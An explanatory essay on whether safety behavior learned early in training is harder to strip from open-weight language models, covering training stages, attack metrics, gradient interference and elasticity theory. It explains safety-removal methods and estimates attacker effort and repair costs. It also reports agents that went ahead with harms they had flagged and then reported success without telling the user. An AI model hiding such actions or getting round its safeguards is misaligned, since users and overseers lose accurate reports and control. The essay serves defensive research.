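# Does Entangling Safety with General Capability Make It Harder to Remove from a Language Model?

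## What it means for safety to be entangled with capability

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that fix how strongly its internal units act on one another. Developers find these numbers by training the model. They run it on examples and adjust the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the one they want. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

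Developers hope a language model will learn to refuse dangerous requests. Once they publish the weights, though, other people can train that behavior out of it. Researchers disagree about how much this damages the model. Some expect that if a model learned safe behavior early, along with its knowledge of the world, removing that behavior will also remove useful abilities. Others think safe behavior can be removed without such damage, or that the damage is easy to repair. Both groups use the word "entanglement", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

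### How developers build a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of general text, which is by far the longest stage of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts. The resulting base model writes fluently and holds a great deal of information, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant, so it may continue a user's question with five more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it sample conversations to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding the answers that people or automated checks prefer (reinforcement learning).

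Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, in which the base model trains on selected text late in its training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. This phase usually uses more specialized data, such as code and mathematics, and uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training.

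The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), midtraining used 100 billion, and practice on long documents used another 50 to 100 billion. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, producing the finished base model took about 47 days, including only a day and a half of midtraining. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. It used 45 billion tokens according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining total.

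Most safety training happens during post-training, the short final stage of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) raises the concern that safety added only then may stay shallow, changing the model's behavior but leaving its underlying capabilities largely unchanged. Several groups have therefore moved safety training earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mix it with general reasoning tasks during midtraining, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the training mix before post-training begins.

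### Safety as a disposition

A capability is something a model can do. A safety disposition is a lasting tendency in how it uses its capabilities, such as refusing harmful requests or declining to deceive. People can easily have a capability without a tendency to misuse it. A locksmith can open a stranger's front door but, as a rule, does not. A model may likewise have all the facts about how phishing emails work and explain them to a bank's security staff, but refuse to write one aimed at the bank's customers.

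The disposition is stored in the model's weights, unlike the filters that companies run around their models to block bad inputs and outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change, and whoever runs it can leave the filters out. The disposition comes with the download, but it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, and the holder of the weights can alter those numbers in two broad ways. One is to train the model further on examples that reward compliance. The other is to edit the weights directly, which may target a refusal direction, a single direction in the model's internal activations that carries much of its refusal behavior. A safety-removal attack is a deliberate change of either kind that is meant to end the safe behavior.

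A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and correct mistakes after launch, but it loses both abilities once it publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one, and that a single altered version can reach many users. They add that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and skill to run and fine-tune, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

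Models with their safeguards removed have become common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies on the hosting site Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after October 2025. An automated classifier sorted the models, and nobody checked its results by hand. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of models altered by one editing method alone at over 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

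### Measuring what removal does

Suppose a language model complies with 5 of every 100 harmful test requests and correctly answers 60% of the questions on a general knowledge test. After someone removes its safeguards, it complies with 80 of every 100 harmful requests and scores 57% on the knowledge test.

The share of harmful requests with which a model complies is its attack success rate, or ASR. Here it went from 5% to 80%, so the safety disposition was not durable, durability being how well such a disposition survives later training or editing of the weights. Capability loss is the fall in general ability that accompanies removal, measured against the same model just before:

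capability loss = score before removal − score after removal = 60 − 57 = 3 points

The choice of baseline matters because safety training can itself reduce a model's ability. Researchers call this reduction the safety tax or alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general evaluation minus the same model's score after safety training. If the invented model scored 62% before safety training, the tax was two points, and the attack left the model five points below its original score. A different attack might have raised the score back towards 62%, so the loss in a removal experiment can be negative. Comparing the attacked model with the original base model would combine the change from safety training with the change from the attack.

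Both measurements are rougher than they look. ASR depends on the requests in the test and on who or what judges the answers. Zhao and colleagues use several collections of harmful requests, some blunt and some disguised to get around a model's refusals, and have another language model judge the answers. In their tests, three base models without any assistant training had average ASRs between 25% and 34%. That is well short of total compliance, but some of the remaining answers may be rambling rather than refusals. A high ASR also need not mean competent help, since a badly damaged model could agree to everything and get most of it wrong. This is why ASR should be read together with capability loss. A model with an ASR of 80% and a test score of 20% would comply with most harmful requests but be of very little use to an attacker.

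Capability loss is often too small to distinguish from noise. Zhao and colleagues test each model on up to 300 questions per benchmark, a common sample size. On 300 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of nearly three points, and the difference between two such scores, treated as independent samples, has a standard error of about four. The three-point fall in the example could therefore be due to chance alone. Averaging over many benchmarks or comparing the two models question by question reduces the uncertainty, and a reported loss of a point or two means little without one of these.

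The last quantity is repair effort, the data, compute and skill needed to recover the capability lost when safety was removed. If a day of ordinary training on a rented machine brings the hypothetical model's capability from 57% back to 60%, with its attack success rate still at 80%, the repair costs the attacker one day's machine rental.

### Three claims under one word

In the strict sense, safety is entangled with capability when changing a model's safety disposition always changes its general capability too, because both depend on shared structure. People also use the word more loosely for three claims of increasing strength, and they easily take evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

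In the weakest sense, safety and capability share representations, the patterns of internal activity in which a model encodes things like a topic or a user's apparent purpose. Some sharing would be unsurprising. The idea that a network can spread one concept over many units dates to the 1980s, according to Barez and colleagues, and a unit that takes part in many concepts will probably serve more than one function. Zhao and colleagues give an example of how this sharing could arise. To help a user recover an account, a model needs to know how authentication works and check whether the proposed steps leave the owner in control. The same knowledge lets it recognize a request that would give a stranger access.

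Removing safety may not harm capability, even if both rely on the same information inside the model. Suppose the model in the account example refuses through one small further step, which uses the shared information about who controls the account to turn the answer into a refusal. An attacker who disables that step leaves the shared information intact. ASR rises from 5% to 80% and the test score stays at 60%, even though refusal did depend on the shared information.

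The stronger claim is that removing the safety disposition harms general capability. This claim has to hold for every available removal method, because an attacker can pick the gentlest one. If one method lowers a capability score by fifteen points and another does not lower it at all, the harm was avoidable and the first method was clumsy. An experiment in which removal damages a model therefore gives the claim some support, but a single removal without damage refutes it for that model. Damage also does not show that safety and capability share parts of the model, because a crude edit can spoil weights that have nothing to do with safety.

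Even if removing safety damages a model's general capability, the damage may be easy to repair. For example, the best available attack might lower the test score from 60% to 45%, a serious loss, and a short period of further training on ordinary text might then raise it to 59%. This can happen if the attack disrupts the model's use of what it learned in pretraining without erasing it, so that a little more training restores that use. The attacker also may not need to recover all fifteen points, since someone who wants help with malicious code has no reason to repair the model's knowledge of history.

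Only the strongest claim, that the harm takes too many resources to repair, would by itself deter an attacker. The natural comparison is with the resources needed to get an unsafeguarded model from another source. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute of pretraining, because with that much compute they could train their own model without safeguards. The limit may now be far lower, since an attacker can also download a comparable model that someone else has already altered.

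A model can be hard to make harmful even if its safety is not entangled with its general capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), one research group filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data, and the model became more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities by fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. An attacker would have to teach this model something it never learned, so the result does not bear on whether a disposition to refuse shares anything with a model's remaining abilities.

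### Two kinds of durability

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model to write discharge summaries. The hospital doesn't want a less safe model, but the training rewards only good summaries, so nothing in it preserves the model's refusals, and they may wear away as a side effect. Tse and colleagues class this erosion as an accident risk, which even common and harmless datasets can cause. They list "tamperability" by malicious actors separately, under misuse. A model that withstands one may not withstand the other.

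Much of the encouraging evidence for early safety training concerns the hospital's situation. Zhao and colleagues found that their models with safety midtraining largely kept their low ASR after further training on general data with no safety examples. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that a model that learned safe behavior by imitating another model, which had acquired it in pretraining, held up better under fine-tuning on school mathematics problems than a counterpart that got its safety in post-training. These properties are useful to anyone who adapts models in good faith. They also have a plausible explanation, since if safe answers draw on the same reasoning as ordinary tasks, practice on ordinary tasks may help preserve that reasoning.

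A deliberate attacker trains against the safety disposition itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights and a limited compute budget, and a defender who wants the model to still score high on safety after the attack. But *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker alone decides how long to train, so a defense that survives a given amount of training has been shown to be durable only up to that amount. The paper borrows a practice from earlier work on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, which is to plot the attacker's success against effort, then double the effort and measure again.

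An attacker may use any training data, including harmless data, so a model that withstands every attack within some budget will also withstand the hospital's fine-tuning within that budget. But a model that still refuses harmful requests after a month of fine-tuning on discharge summaries may stop refusing after an afternoon of deliberate attack.

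## The argument that removing entangled safety damages the model

Pretraining uses most of the text and computing in a model's training, so it produces nearly all of the model's general abilities. Supporters of the view that removing safety damages the model argue that safe behavior learned during pretraining will become entangled with those abilities, while safety training in the last few days can only adjust how the model uses them.

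Pretraining also encourages a model to reuse what it learns. Working out what someone in a text is trying to do helps predict the next line of a detective novel, a customer complaint or a court judgment. A model with a limited number of weights does better by learning this skill once rather than separately for each kind of text. It therefore learns shared representations, or features, such as one for "this person is concealing a motive", and uses each of them for many tasks.

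Text can also teach a disposition. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the facts and adding an explanation of the harm. One rewrite turned the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent answers a child's questions about the picture. A model trained on this conversation learns some history and an attitude towards it from the same words, through the same weight updates. Supporters expect the model to represent both with the same features. Later training against the attitude would then disturb those features and whatever else depends on them.

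The weakest step in this argument is the inference that things learned together are stored together. A network could store the history in one place and add the attitude as a small, separate piece. Skills that help with many kinds of text are likely to share storage because the network reuses them, but it is less clear that refusal is such a skill.

### What one training step does to other abilities

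The claim that changing one behavior disturbs another has a simple mathematical form. The training loss on a set of examples measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, so lower is better. (Capability loss is a different quantity, though a higher training loss on capability tasks usually means lower test scores.) The gradient of the training loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient.

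Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, in which the desired output is a compliant answer to a dangerous request. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on capability tasks, and let η be the size of the step. A small step along −g_h changes the training loss on capability tasks, L_c, by about

ΔL_c ≈ −η (g_h · g_c)

The dot product g_h · g_c multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and L_c rises. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls this interference and uses "synergy" for the opposite case, in which both losses fall.

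Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_h = (3, 1), g_c = (−1, 2) and η = 0.01. The dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the loss on capability tasks rises by about 0.01. The loss on harmful examples falls by about 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.1. If g_c were (−1, 3) instead, the dot product would be zero and the step would barely change the loss on capability tasks.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes training networks to make the dot products between gradients of different examples large, on the reasoning that a network will then share weights where gradients agree and keep them separate where they conflict. Ordinary pretraining has no such explicit goal, but supporters can argue that it has a similar effect. If the gradients for safe behavior and general skill point the same way during pretraining, the two come to share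 weights. An attacker who reverses the gradient for safe behavior would then be working against general skill as well.

The reversal is unlikely to be exact, though. A harmful example is also fluent and perhaps accurate writing, and training on it reinforces those qualities. That part of g_h aligns with g_c and reduces the interference.

The formula also covers only one step, straight down the harmful gradient. Strict entanglement requires every step that lowers the harmful loss to raise the training loss on some ability that matters. With a single ability, this would happen only if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, which is very unlikely among billions of weights. But each further ability rules out more of the directions that lower the harmful loss without raising the training loss on any ability. The argument therefore gets stronger as more abilities depend on the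 same features as safety, which is why its supporters care so much about the reuse of features.

Some evidence for interference comes from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method that uses a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions in the weights matter for capability, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along them. Adding this correction to the same safety training raised the average gain across the paper's benchmarks from 34% to 43% for one model and from 20% to 33% for another. The improvement suggests that safety updates do overlap with directions that support general skill, but that much of the overlap is avoidable, which weakens the case for relying on it to protect safety. The paper calls interference one of several causes of the safety tax, alongside the choice of data and poorly calibrated refusals.

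The formula is also accurate only for a small step, and an attack takes many. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which training on an unrelated subject such as mathematics erodes safety. Two unrelated gradients in a model with billions of weights should be nearly at right angles, so the expected harm to safety is close to zero. The paper argues that this holds only at the start and that training dynamics bring the two into conflict. If the same happens when somebody trains a model to be harmful, the attack could damage the model's general capability even if the first step does not.

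### The onion and the prior

Maini and colleagues base their approach on the claim that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training redirects or suppresses what a model learned earlier but does not remove it. They call this the Outer Onion Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, post-training can peel away risks near the surface of a model's behavior, but risks absorbed early in pretraining lie near the core and are much harder to remove. They conclude that if the core is unsafe, no amount of tuning the outer layers will be enough.

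The hypothesis, as they state it, is about risks. Applying it to safe behavior assumes that depth protects good tendencies as well as bad ones. That assumption is reasonable, and their safety-pretrained models did stay safer than ordinary ones after further training on math problems. But the difficulty of unlearning lies in removing information, such as how to make something dangerous, and an attacker who wants a model to stop refusing does not need it to forget anything.

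*Alignment Pretraining* describes what early training leaves behind more precisely, as an alignment prior. This is the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. To measure it, the researchers gave their models thousands of scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. On one set of scenarios, a base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model also trained on synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI.

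On this account, post-training shifts an existing prior rather than creating a character from nothing, and if later training undoes the shift, a model with a good prior falls back to something fairly safe. This is an argument that safety is durable. The alignment prior measures which action a model is likely to choose, so it gives no information about whether changing the prior would make the model worse at algebra.

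Two details in the same paper cast doubt on the idea that a model must learn safety alongside general ability. Adding the synthetic text only during the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, even though the model had already learned most of what it knew by then. The paper also leaves open whether early safety training still matters in models with much more post-training compute than the ones it tested. As developers put more compute into the later stages, the premise that pretraining dominates becomes weaker.

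### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed theory of why the effects of early training should persist through later training. It defines elasticity as a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. It explains this tendency by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

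The better a model predicts text, the shorter the file it can compress that text into. If it gives the next word a probability of one half, a good code can record that word in one bit, and if it gives a probability of 1 in 1,024, the word takes ten bits. A model of limited size cannot compress all its training text perfectly. Ji and colleagues assume that a model trained on several datasets learns an average of their probabilities, weighted by dataset size. The model therefore fits the largest dataset best.

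Ji and colleagues then consider adding a small third dataset to a large one (pretraining) and a medium one (safety training). Under their theorem, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, and if the pretraining data is k times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For Olmo 3, k would be about 130, counting all post-training text as safety data (5.9 trillion tokens against 45 billion). Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the softer one stretches further.

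Their experiments on small models support the general picture. They fine-tuned three base models and saved copies along the way. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others were large (0.1666 against 0.2346). The two directions use different target texts, so the difference could be partly because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

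In a second experiment, models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but after training on unsafe examples they became less safe than models that had seen fewer safe ones. Their safety fell steeply at first and then leveled off, as expected if they had returned to their pretraining behavior. The effect grew with model size, up to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a particular distribution of the data and that they did not track elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

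Taken at face value, elasticity is bad for safety, because safe behavior from post-training is the soft spring. Supporters of early safety want to make it part of the stiff one. If safe behavior belongs to the pretraining distribution, an attack large enough to stretch it would also have to stretch everything else in that distribution, including the model's general abilities. This is the best argument from elasticity that removing safety damages the model.

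However, the theorem ignores the order of training, so it implies that the amount of text behind a behavior protects it and that learning it early gives no advantage. The synthetic text in *Alignment Pretraining* made up about 1% of the training data. If the model treats that text as a separate small dataset, the safe behavior it teaches is still easy to remove. That behavior is as hard to remove as what the model learned from the other 99% only if the two are already entangled, which is the point in dispute.

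### Tying misalignment to incompetence

The boldest version of the argument came from a commenter in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, who speculated that developers might design pretraining so that misalignment and incompetence become deeply entangled in the weights. Strengthening the model's misaligned character would then also strengthen its incompetence, so anyone who drew out malicious intent would cause the model's abilities to collapse.

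The proposal relies on the way base models learn characters from text. If every malicious AI in the training data also does its work badly, malice and incompetence are parts of one character, and a model that becomes malicious should also become incompetent. Harmful examples would then push the weights towards a character that does badly on capability tasks, so g_h and g_c in the formula would oppose each other. Developers could arrange this by choosing the training text. Methods such as *SDD* (2025) pursue the same coupling more directly, by preparing a model so that malicious fine-tuning impairs its general abilities.

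Models do seem to group some traits in this way. Training on narrowly unsafe data can make a well-behaved model misaligned across many subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Good behaviors also tend to occur together. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* takes this as a sign that weak AI systems may be easier to tune than expected, but doubts that the "goodness" inside a model matches real goodness. Both findings link one kind of conduct to another, whereas the proposal needs a link between conduct and capability.

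Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that some models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value, so that how moral something is influences their judgments of its grammar or price too much, relative to human norms. A model that confuses virtue with correctness in its judgments might also do so in its own work. But the researchers repaired the confusion by removing the activity associated with morality, so the entanglement could be undone in this case.

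Another commenter doubted that the proposal would work even if a model came to associate malicious AI with stupidity because it had never read about a brilliant malicious AI. A user could still ask the model to answer as a genius villain. The commenter added that heavy reinforcement learning might break the association, which seems likely when the training rewards correct solutions no matter which character produces them.

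The objection about the villain is hard to answer. Novels, history books and crime reports are full of clever and wicked people, and a model that learns from them will have that combination available. A developer could remove that material, but the model would then be worse at fiction, history and the analysis of real attacks. The developer would have removed much of the capability that the scheme was meant to make an attacker lose.

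### What the argument predicts

If removing entangled safety does damage a model, experiments should find several things:

- Before any attack, the gradients on harmful examples and on capability tasks should oppose each other. The opposition should be stronger in a model that learned safety in pretraining than in a matched model that learned it in post-training.
- No removal method should leave a model with a high ASR and an unchanged capability score.
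- The same attack should cost the model with early safety more than its matched counterpart.
- The damage should be worst in abilities that plausibly share features with safe behavior, such as working out a user's purpose or foreseeing consequences. An equal fall in spelling and arithmetic would look more like general wear.
- If misalignment brings incompetence with it, a model that takes on a malicious character should do worse on ordinary tests, and a request to play a brilliant villain should not restore its scores.
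- Ordinary training that repairs a damaged model should bring back some of its safe behavior, because both rest on the same features. If the test scores recover and the ASR stays high, the model did not need its safety disposition in order to be capable.

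## The argument that safety can be separated or the damage repaired

Critics of the entanglement argument have two independent replies. The first is that refusal is a small choice a model makes using knowledge it would have anyway, so an attacker can remove the choice and keep the knowledge. The second accepts that removing refusal may damage the model, but holds that ordinary further training repairs the damage without bringing safety back. If that repair is easy, it hardly matters whether refusal can be removed without damage.

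### The knowledge needed to refuse

As in the account-recovery example, a model has to know something about a danger before it can refuse to help with it. A model that knew no chemistry would not recognize the danger in a question about which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

A pharmacist who refuses to dispense two drugs together because they interact has to know about the interaction, but would still know about it after dispensing them for a bribe. The refusal depends on the knowledge. The entanglement argument also requires the knowledge to depend on the refusal, so that removing the refusal damages the knowledge, and nothing in the example suggests that it does.

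If refusal is only a small step beyond recognizing harm, a model should still recognize harm after it stops refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this in three chat models. Fine-tuning made the models accept harmful requests but barely changed their internal assessment of which requests were harmful. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), greatly strengthening a model's recognition of harm did not by itself make it refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work in which post-training changed the refusal direction but kept the model's representations of knowledge.

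Agents' behavior also shows that they can recognize a harm and still cause it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks in which the harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. It asked the agents about the pages and also let them act on the same pages. Although nobody had attacked the agents, they carried out between 18% and 51% of the harms, and they had answered STOP when asked about 81–89% of those. One agent noted a potential safety issue in its own reasoning, went ahead, and reported success without telling the user. In some of the failures, though, the agents did not see the harm. Agents that did not reason before answering said STOP to 62–73% of the harmful tasks, but also to 38–44% of harmless counterparts.

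Safety training also seems to change little of a model's output, which supports the case for separability. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found most of the difference in the first few words of a reply, where phrases such as "I cannot" appear. Even models without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers started their replies with such a phrase. A model could therefore score well on safety after learning little more than how to open its reply.

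*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as the normal condition of current models. Its defense replaces the opening phrase with an explicit decision about the request, which the model commits to before it replies. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. So even a method meant to strengthen safety left it dependent on a separate step before the answer.

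This evidence doesn't fully answer supporters of early safety training, because most of it comes from models that learned to refuse in post-training, and supporters already expect safety learned that late to be easy to remove. It is also mostly about refusal, which is only one part of safe behavior. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that localized components point to some modularity in refusal, but rejects the inference that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Declining to deceive a user over a long task looks less like a single choice at the start of a reply than refusal does, and a model that weighs consequences throughout may not do so in any one place.

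The argument from knowledge applies no matter when a model learned to refuse, but it shows only that refusal needs knowledge. A model could still have built some of its other skills on the same habits of caution, and only an experiment on a model that was trained for safety early could settle whether it did.

### Partial overlap

Many cases lie between clean separation and strict entanglement. If safety and general ability partly overlap, changing safety might also reduce some ability, and simple geometry gives a rough idea of how much protection the overlap offers. The calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Its central step comes from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which uses it to protect general ability during safety training.

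If we scale the two gradients from the interference formula, g_h for harmful examples and g_c for capability tasks, to length 1, their dot product c is the cosine of the angle between them. The gradients are at right angles when c = 0 and exactly opposed when c = −1. A step of size η down g_h lowers the loss on harmful examples by about η. If c is negative, the step also raises the training loss on capability tasks by about η|c|.

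Now suppose the attacker insists that the training loss on capability tasks stay where it is. The part of g_h that lies along g_c is c·g_c. Subtracting it leaves g_h − c·g_c, which is at right angles to g_c, since g_c · (g_h − c·g_c) = c − c = 0. A step along what is left lowers the harmful loss by

η g_h · (g_h − c·g_c) = η (1 − c²)

At c = −0.5, the harmful loss still falls at 75% of the unhindered rate. At c = −0.8, the rate is 36%, so the attack takes about 2.8 times as many steps. At c = −0.99, where the two gradients are almost exactly opposed, the rate is 2% and the attack takes about 50 times as many steps, which would turn an hour of computing into about two days.

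Even this overstates the obstacle, because the leftover gradient is shorter than the original, so the steps are shorter too. For steps of equal length, the rate is √(1 − c²), or 60% and 14% in the last two cases, which means taking about 1.7 and 7 times as many steps.

Additional abilities make the obstacle larger. If their gradients are at right angles to one another, the sum of the squared cosines replaces c². Ten abilities, each with a cosine of only −0.3, would leave 1 − 10 × 0.09 = 10% of the unhindered rate. This example quantifies the supporters' point about reused features by showing how many mild conflicts can add up to a serious one. But the rate reaches zero only when the squared cosines add up to 1. A smaller sum slows the attacker without forcing a loss of ability.

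The result holds only near the model's current weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, so c might be −0.3 at the start of an attack and −0.9 later, or the reverse. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports this problem in its defensive setting. Before safety training, one of its models answered 3.33% of a set of hard factual questions correctly. After training, it answered 3.35% correctly if the researchers had kept re-estimating the protected directions, but only 1.50% if they had estimated them once, which was no better than with no protection (1.57%).

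The calculation also protects only the abilities that someone chose to measure. In the same paper, protecting only helpfulness lowered the score on the factual questions to 1.94%. Protecting only truthfulness kept it at 3.17% but left the model slightly worse at following instructions. The scores and the differences between them are small, but they fit the mathematics, which gives no guarantee about abilities outside the chosen set. An attacker who checks a few benchmarks might end up with a model that is worse at many untested tasks. Whether that matters depends on what the attacker wants the model for.

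### What ordinary training brings back

Suppose removing a model's safeguards has made it worse at languages, arithmetic and following a long argument, and someone then trains it to translate contracts. Every clause it gets wrong raises the training loss, so the training restores its grammar, its arithmetic and its ability to track which party owes what. Whether the model would refuse to write a phishing email doesn't affect the loss, so the training doesn't push it toward or away from refusing.

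The general form of this argument comes from writing about much more advanced AI. MIRI is a research institute long concerned with the dangers of such systems, and its *AGI Ruin* argues that reality "hits back" at a false belief, because the belief leads to a wrong prediction and the next training update corrects it. Training doesn't similarly correct a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares good reasoning to an attractor well. Many kinds of training push a system into it because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. But he argues that good reasoning leaves the system's goal open, and that no similar force pulls the goal toward what people want.

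*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, compares two cases. In one, a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When it later applies the rule while modeling a suspension bridge, the code fails or the bridge behaves absurdly, so the model can trace the error and drop the rule. In the other, a model trained to be nice has also learned to want people to depend on it. It may notice this, but whether it treats this as a flaw depends only on its own values. The essay adds that capability is a broad target, since a developer who meant to train on weather data but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a model that knew more than before.

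An attacker can therefore use nearly any competent text to help restore a damaged model's capabilities, while safe behavior returns only if someone deliberately trains it. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, argues that AI systems become more likely to drift into misalignment the more often people modify them, and many people can modify an open-weight model in turn.

These essays rely heavily on analogy, especially with evolution. Humans evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, then invented contraception, and few people regard the mismatch as an error to correct. The essays include no measurements of a language model losing and regaining its skills, and much of their argument concerns systems that reflect on their own goals. The contract example depends only on the repair data being neutral about refusal, as most useful text is.

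Training on contracts does affect some of what people call safety, because it penalizes a model for inventing a payment term and so discourages some kinds of fabrication. The models with safety midtraining, which kept most of their reduction in attack success rate (ASR) through further general training, may also have benefited from such overlap. But an attacked model would have to regain a disposition that those models still had.

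Some writers think alignment generalizes further than capability. *Sharp Left Turn discourse* summarizes their argument that a robust motivation to be obedient or harmless can guide a system in a wide variety of situations. The usual response is to question whether the motivation was ever robust. This objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because the attacker is trying to remove that motivation.

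Elasticity could either help or hinder an attacker who tries to repair a damaged model. Ji and colleagues expect it to make possible what they call inverse alignment, the return of an aligned model to its earlier state with far less data than the alignment took. In an ordinary model, pretraining behavior includes general ability and few reliable refusals, so reverting to it would accomplish part of the attacker's repair. In a model that learned safe behavior during pretraining, the same tendency to revert might restore that behavior along with the ability. This is the best answer that supporters of early safety have to the repair argument, though it again assumes that the model would also revert to what it learned from the safe text.

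### Making safe behavior useful

If safe behavior fades because nothing rewards it, developers could try to design training that rewards it. *Making alignment a law of the universe*, an essay from the blog *Working Through AI*, proposes this. The essay calls a skill instrumentally valuable if, like fast typing, it helps with many goals without being a goal itself. During pretraining a model's task is to predict text, so patterns in the text act on it like laws of nature. If much of the internet described devices that reverse gravity, a model would learn to put them in its rocket designs, and post-training against them would suppress the habit without erasing it. The essay applies the same reasoning to deception, because human writing is full of it and understanding it helps a model predict that writing.

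The proposed remedy is to have a strong model rate passages in a pretraining corpus against a set of principles and rewrite the bad ones. Researchers would then train one small model on the original corpus and another on the revised one, and compare their alignment and general ability. The essay quotes an estimate of $187,500 for revising GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens, but notes that prices seemed to be about twice those assumed. Maini and colleagues followed much the same plan when they rewrote web pages. In a later stage, each model would revise its successor's training data, to test whether alignment improves over several rounds or general ability collapses.

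If safe conduct made a model better at its tasks, repair training that restored its capability would restore its safety too. But the attacker chooses the repair tasks. A student whose teacher takes off marks for rudeness will learn to write polite algebra, and can drop the politeness under a teacher who does not care without losing any of the algebra. To hold against an attacker, good conduct has to be part of how the model solves the problem; making it a condition for a good score is not enough. A commenter asked the essay's author whether permanently aligning an AI agent's environment was any easier than aligning the agent. The author replied that it was not, and that for perfect alignment the two amount to the same thing.

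Some good conduct probably does meet the stricter condition. Working out what a user actually wants, checking one's own work and admitting uncertainty help with almost any task, so ordinary training would tend to restore them. But an attacker also benefits from a model that understands the user and works carefully. The attacker wants to remove the model's refusal of clear requests for something harmful, and it is hard to think of an ordinary task that this refusal helps with.

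### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect that an attacker can remove refusal from a model that learned it only in post-training while doing little damage to the model, so experiments on such models cannot decide between them. An informative experiment would compare two models that differ only in when they learned safety.

| Measurement | If removal damages the model | If safety separates cleanly | If the damage is repairable |
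|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores after the gentlest removal from the model with early safety | Fall whatever the method | Hold steady with at least one method | May fall a long way |
| Capability loss compared with the matched model | Larger with early safety | About the same | Larger at first, then the gap closes |
| Ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones | Declines along with refusal | Survives | Declines, then returns while the model still complies |
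| Ordinary training after removal | Refusals return with the scores | Little to restore | Scores return and ASR stays high |

If safety and capability overlap only partially, an attacker who uses ten times the compute should be able to reach the same attack success rate with less damage to capability. Under strict entanglement, there is a minimum capability loss that extra effort cannot reduce. An experiment at a single compute budget cannot distinguish the two cases, because a rushed attack will appear to cause a large capability loss in both.

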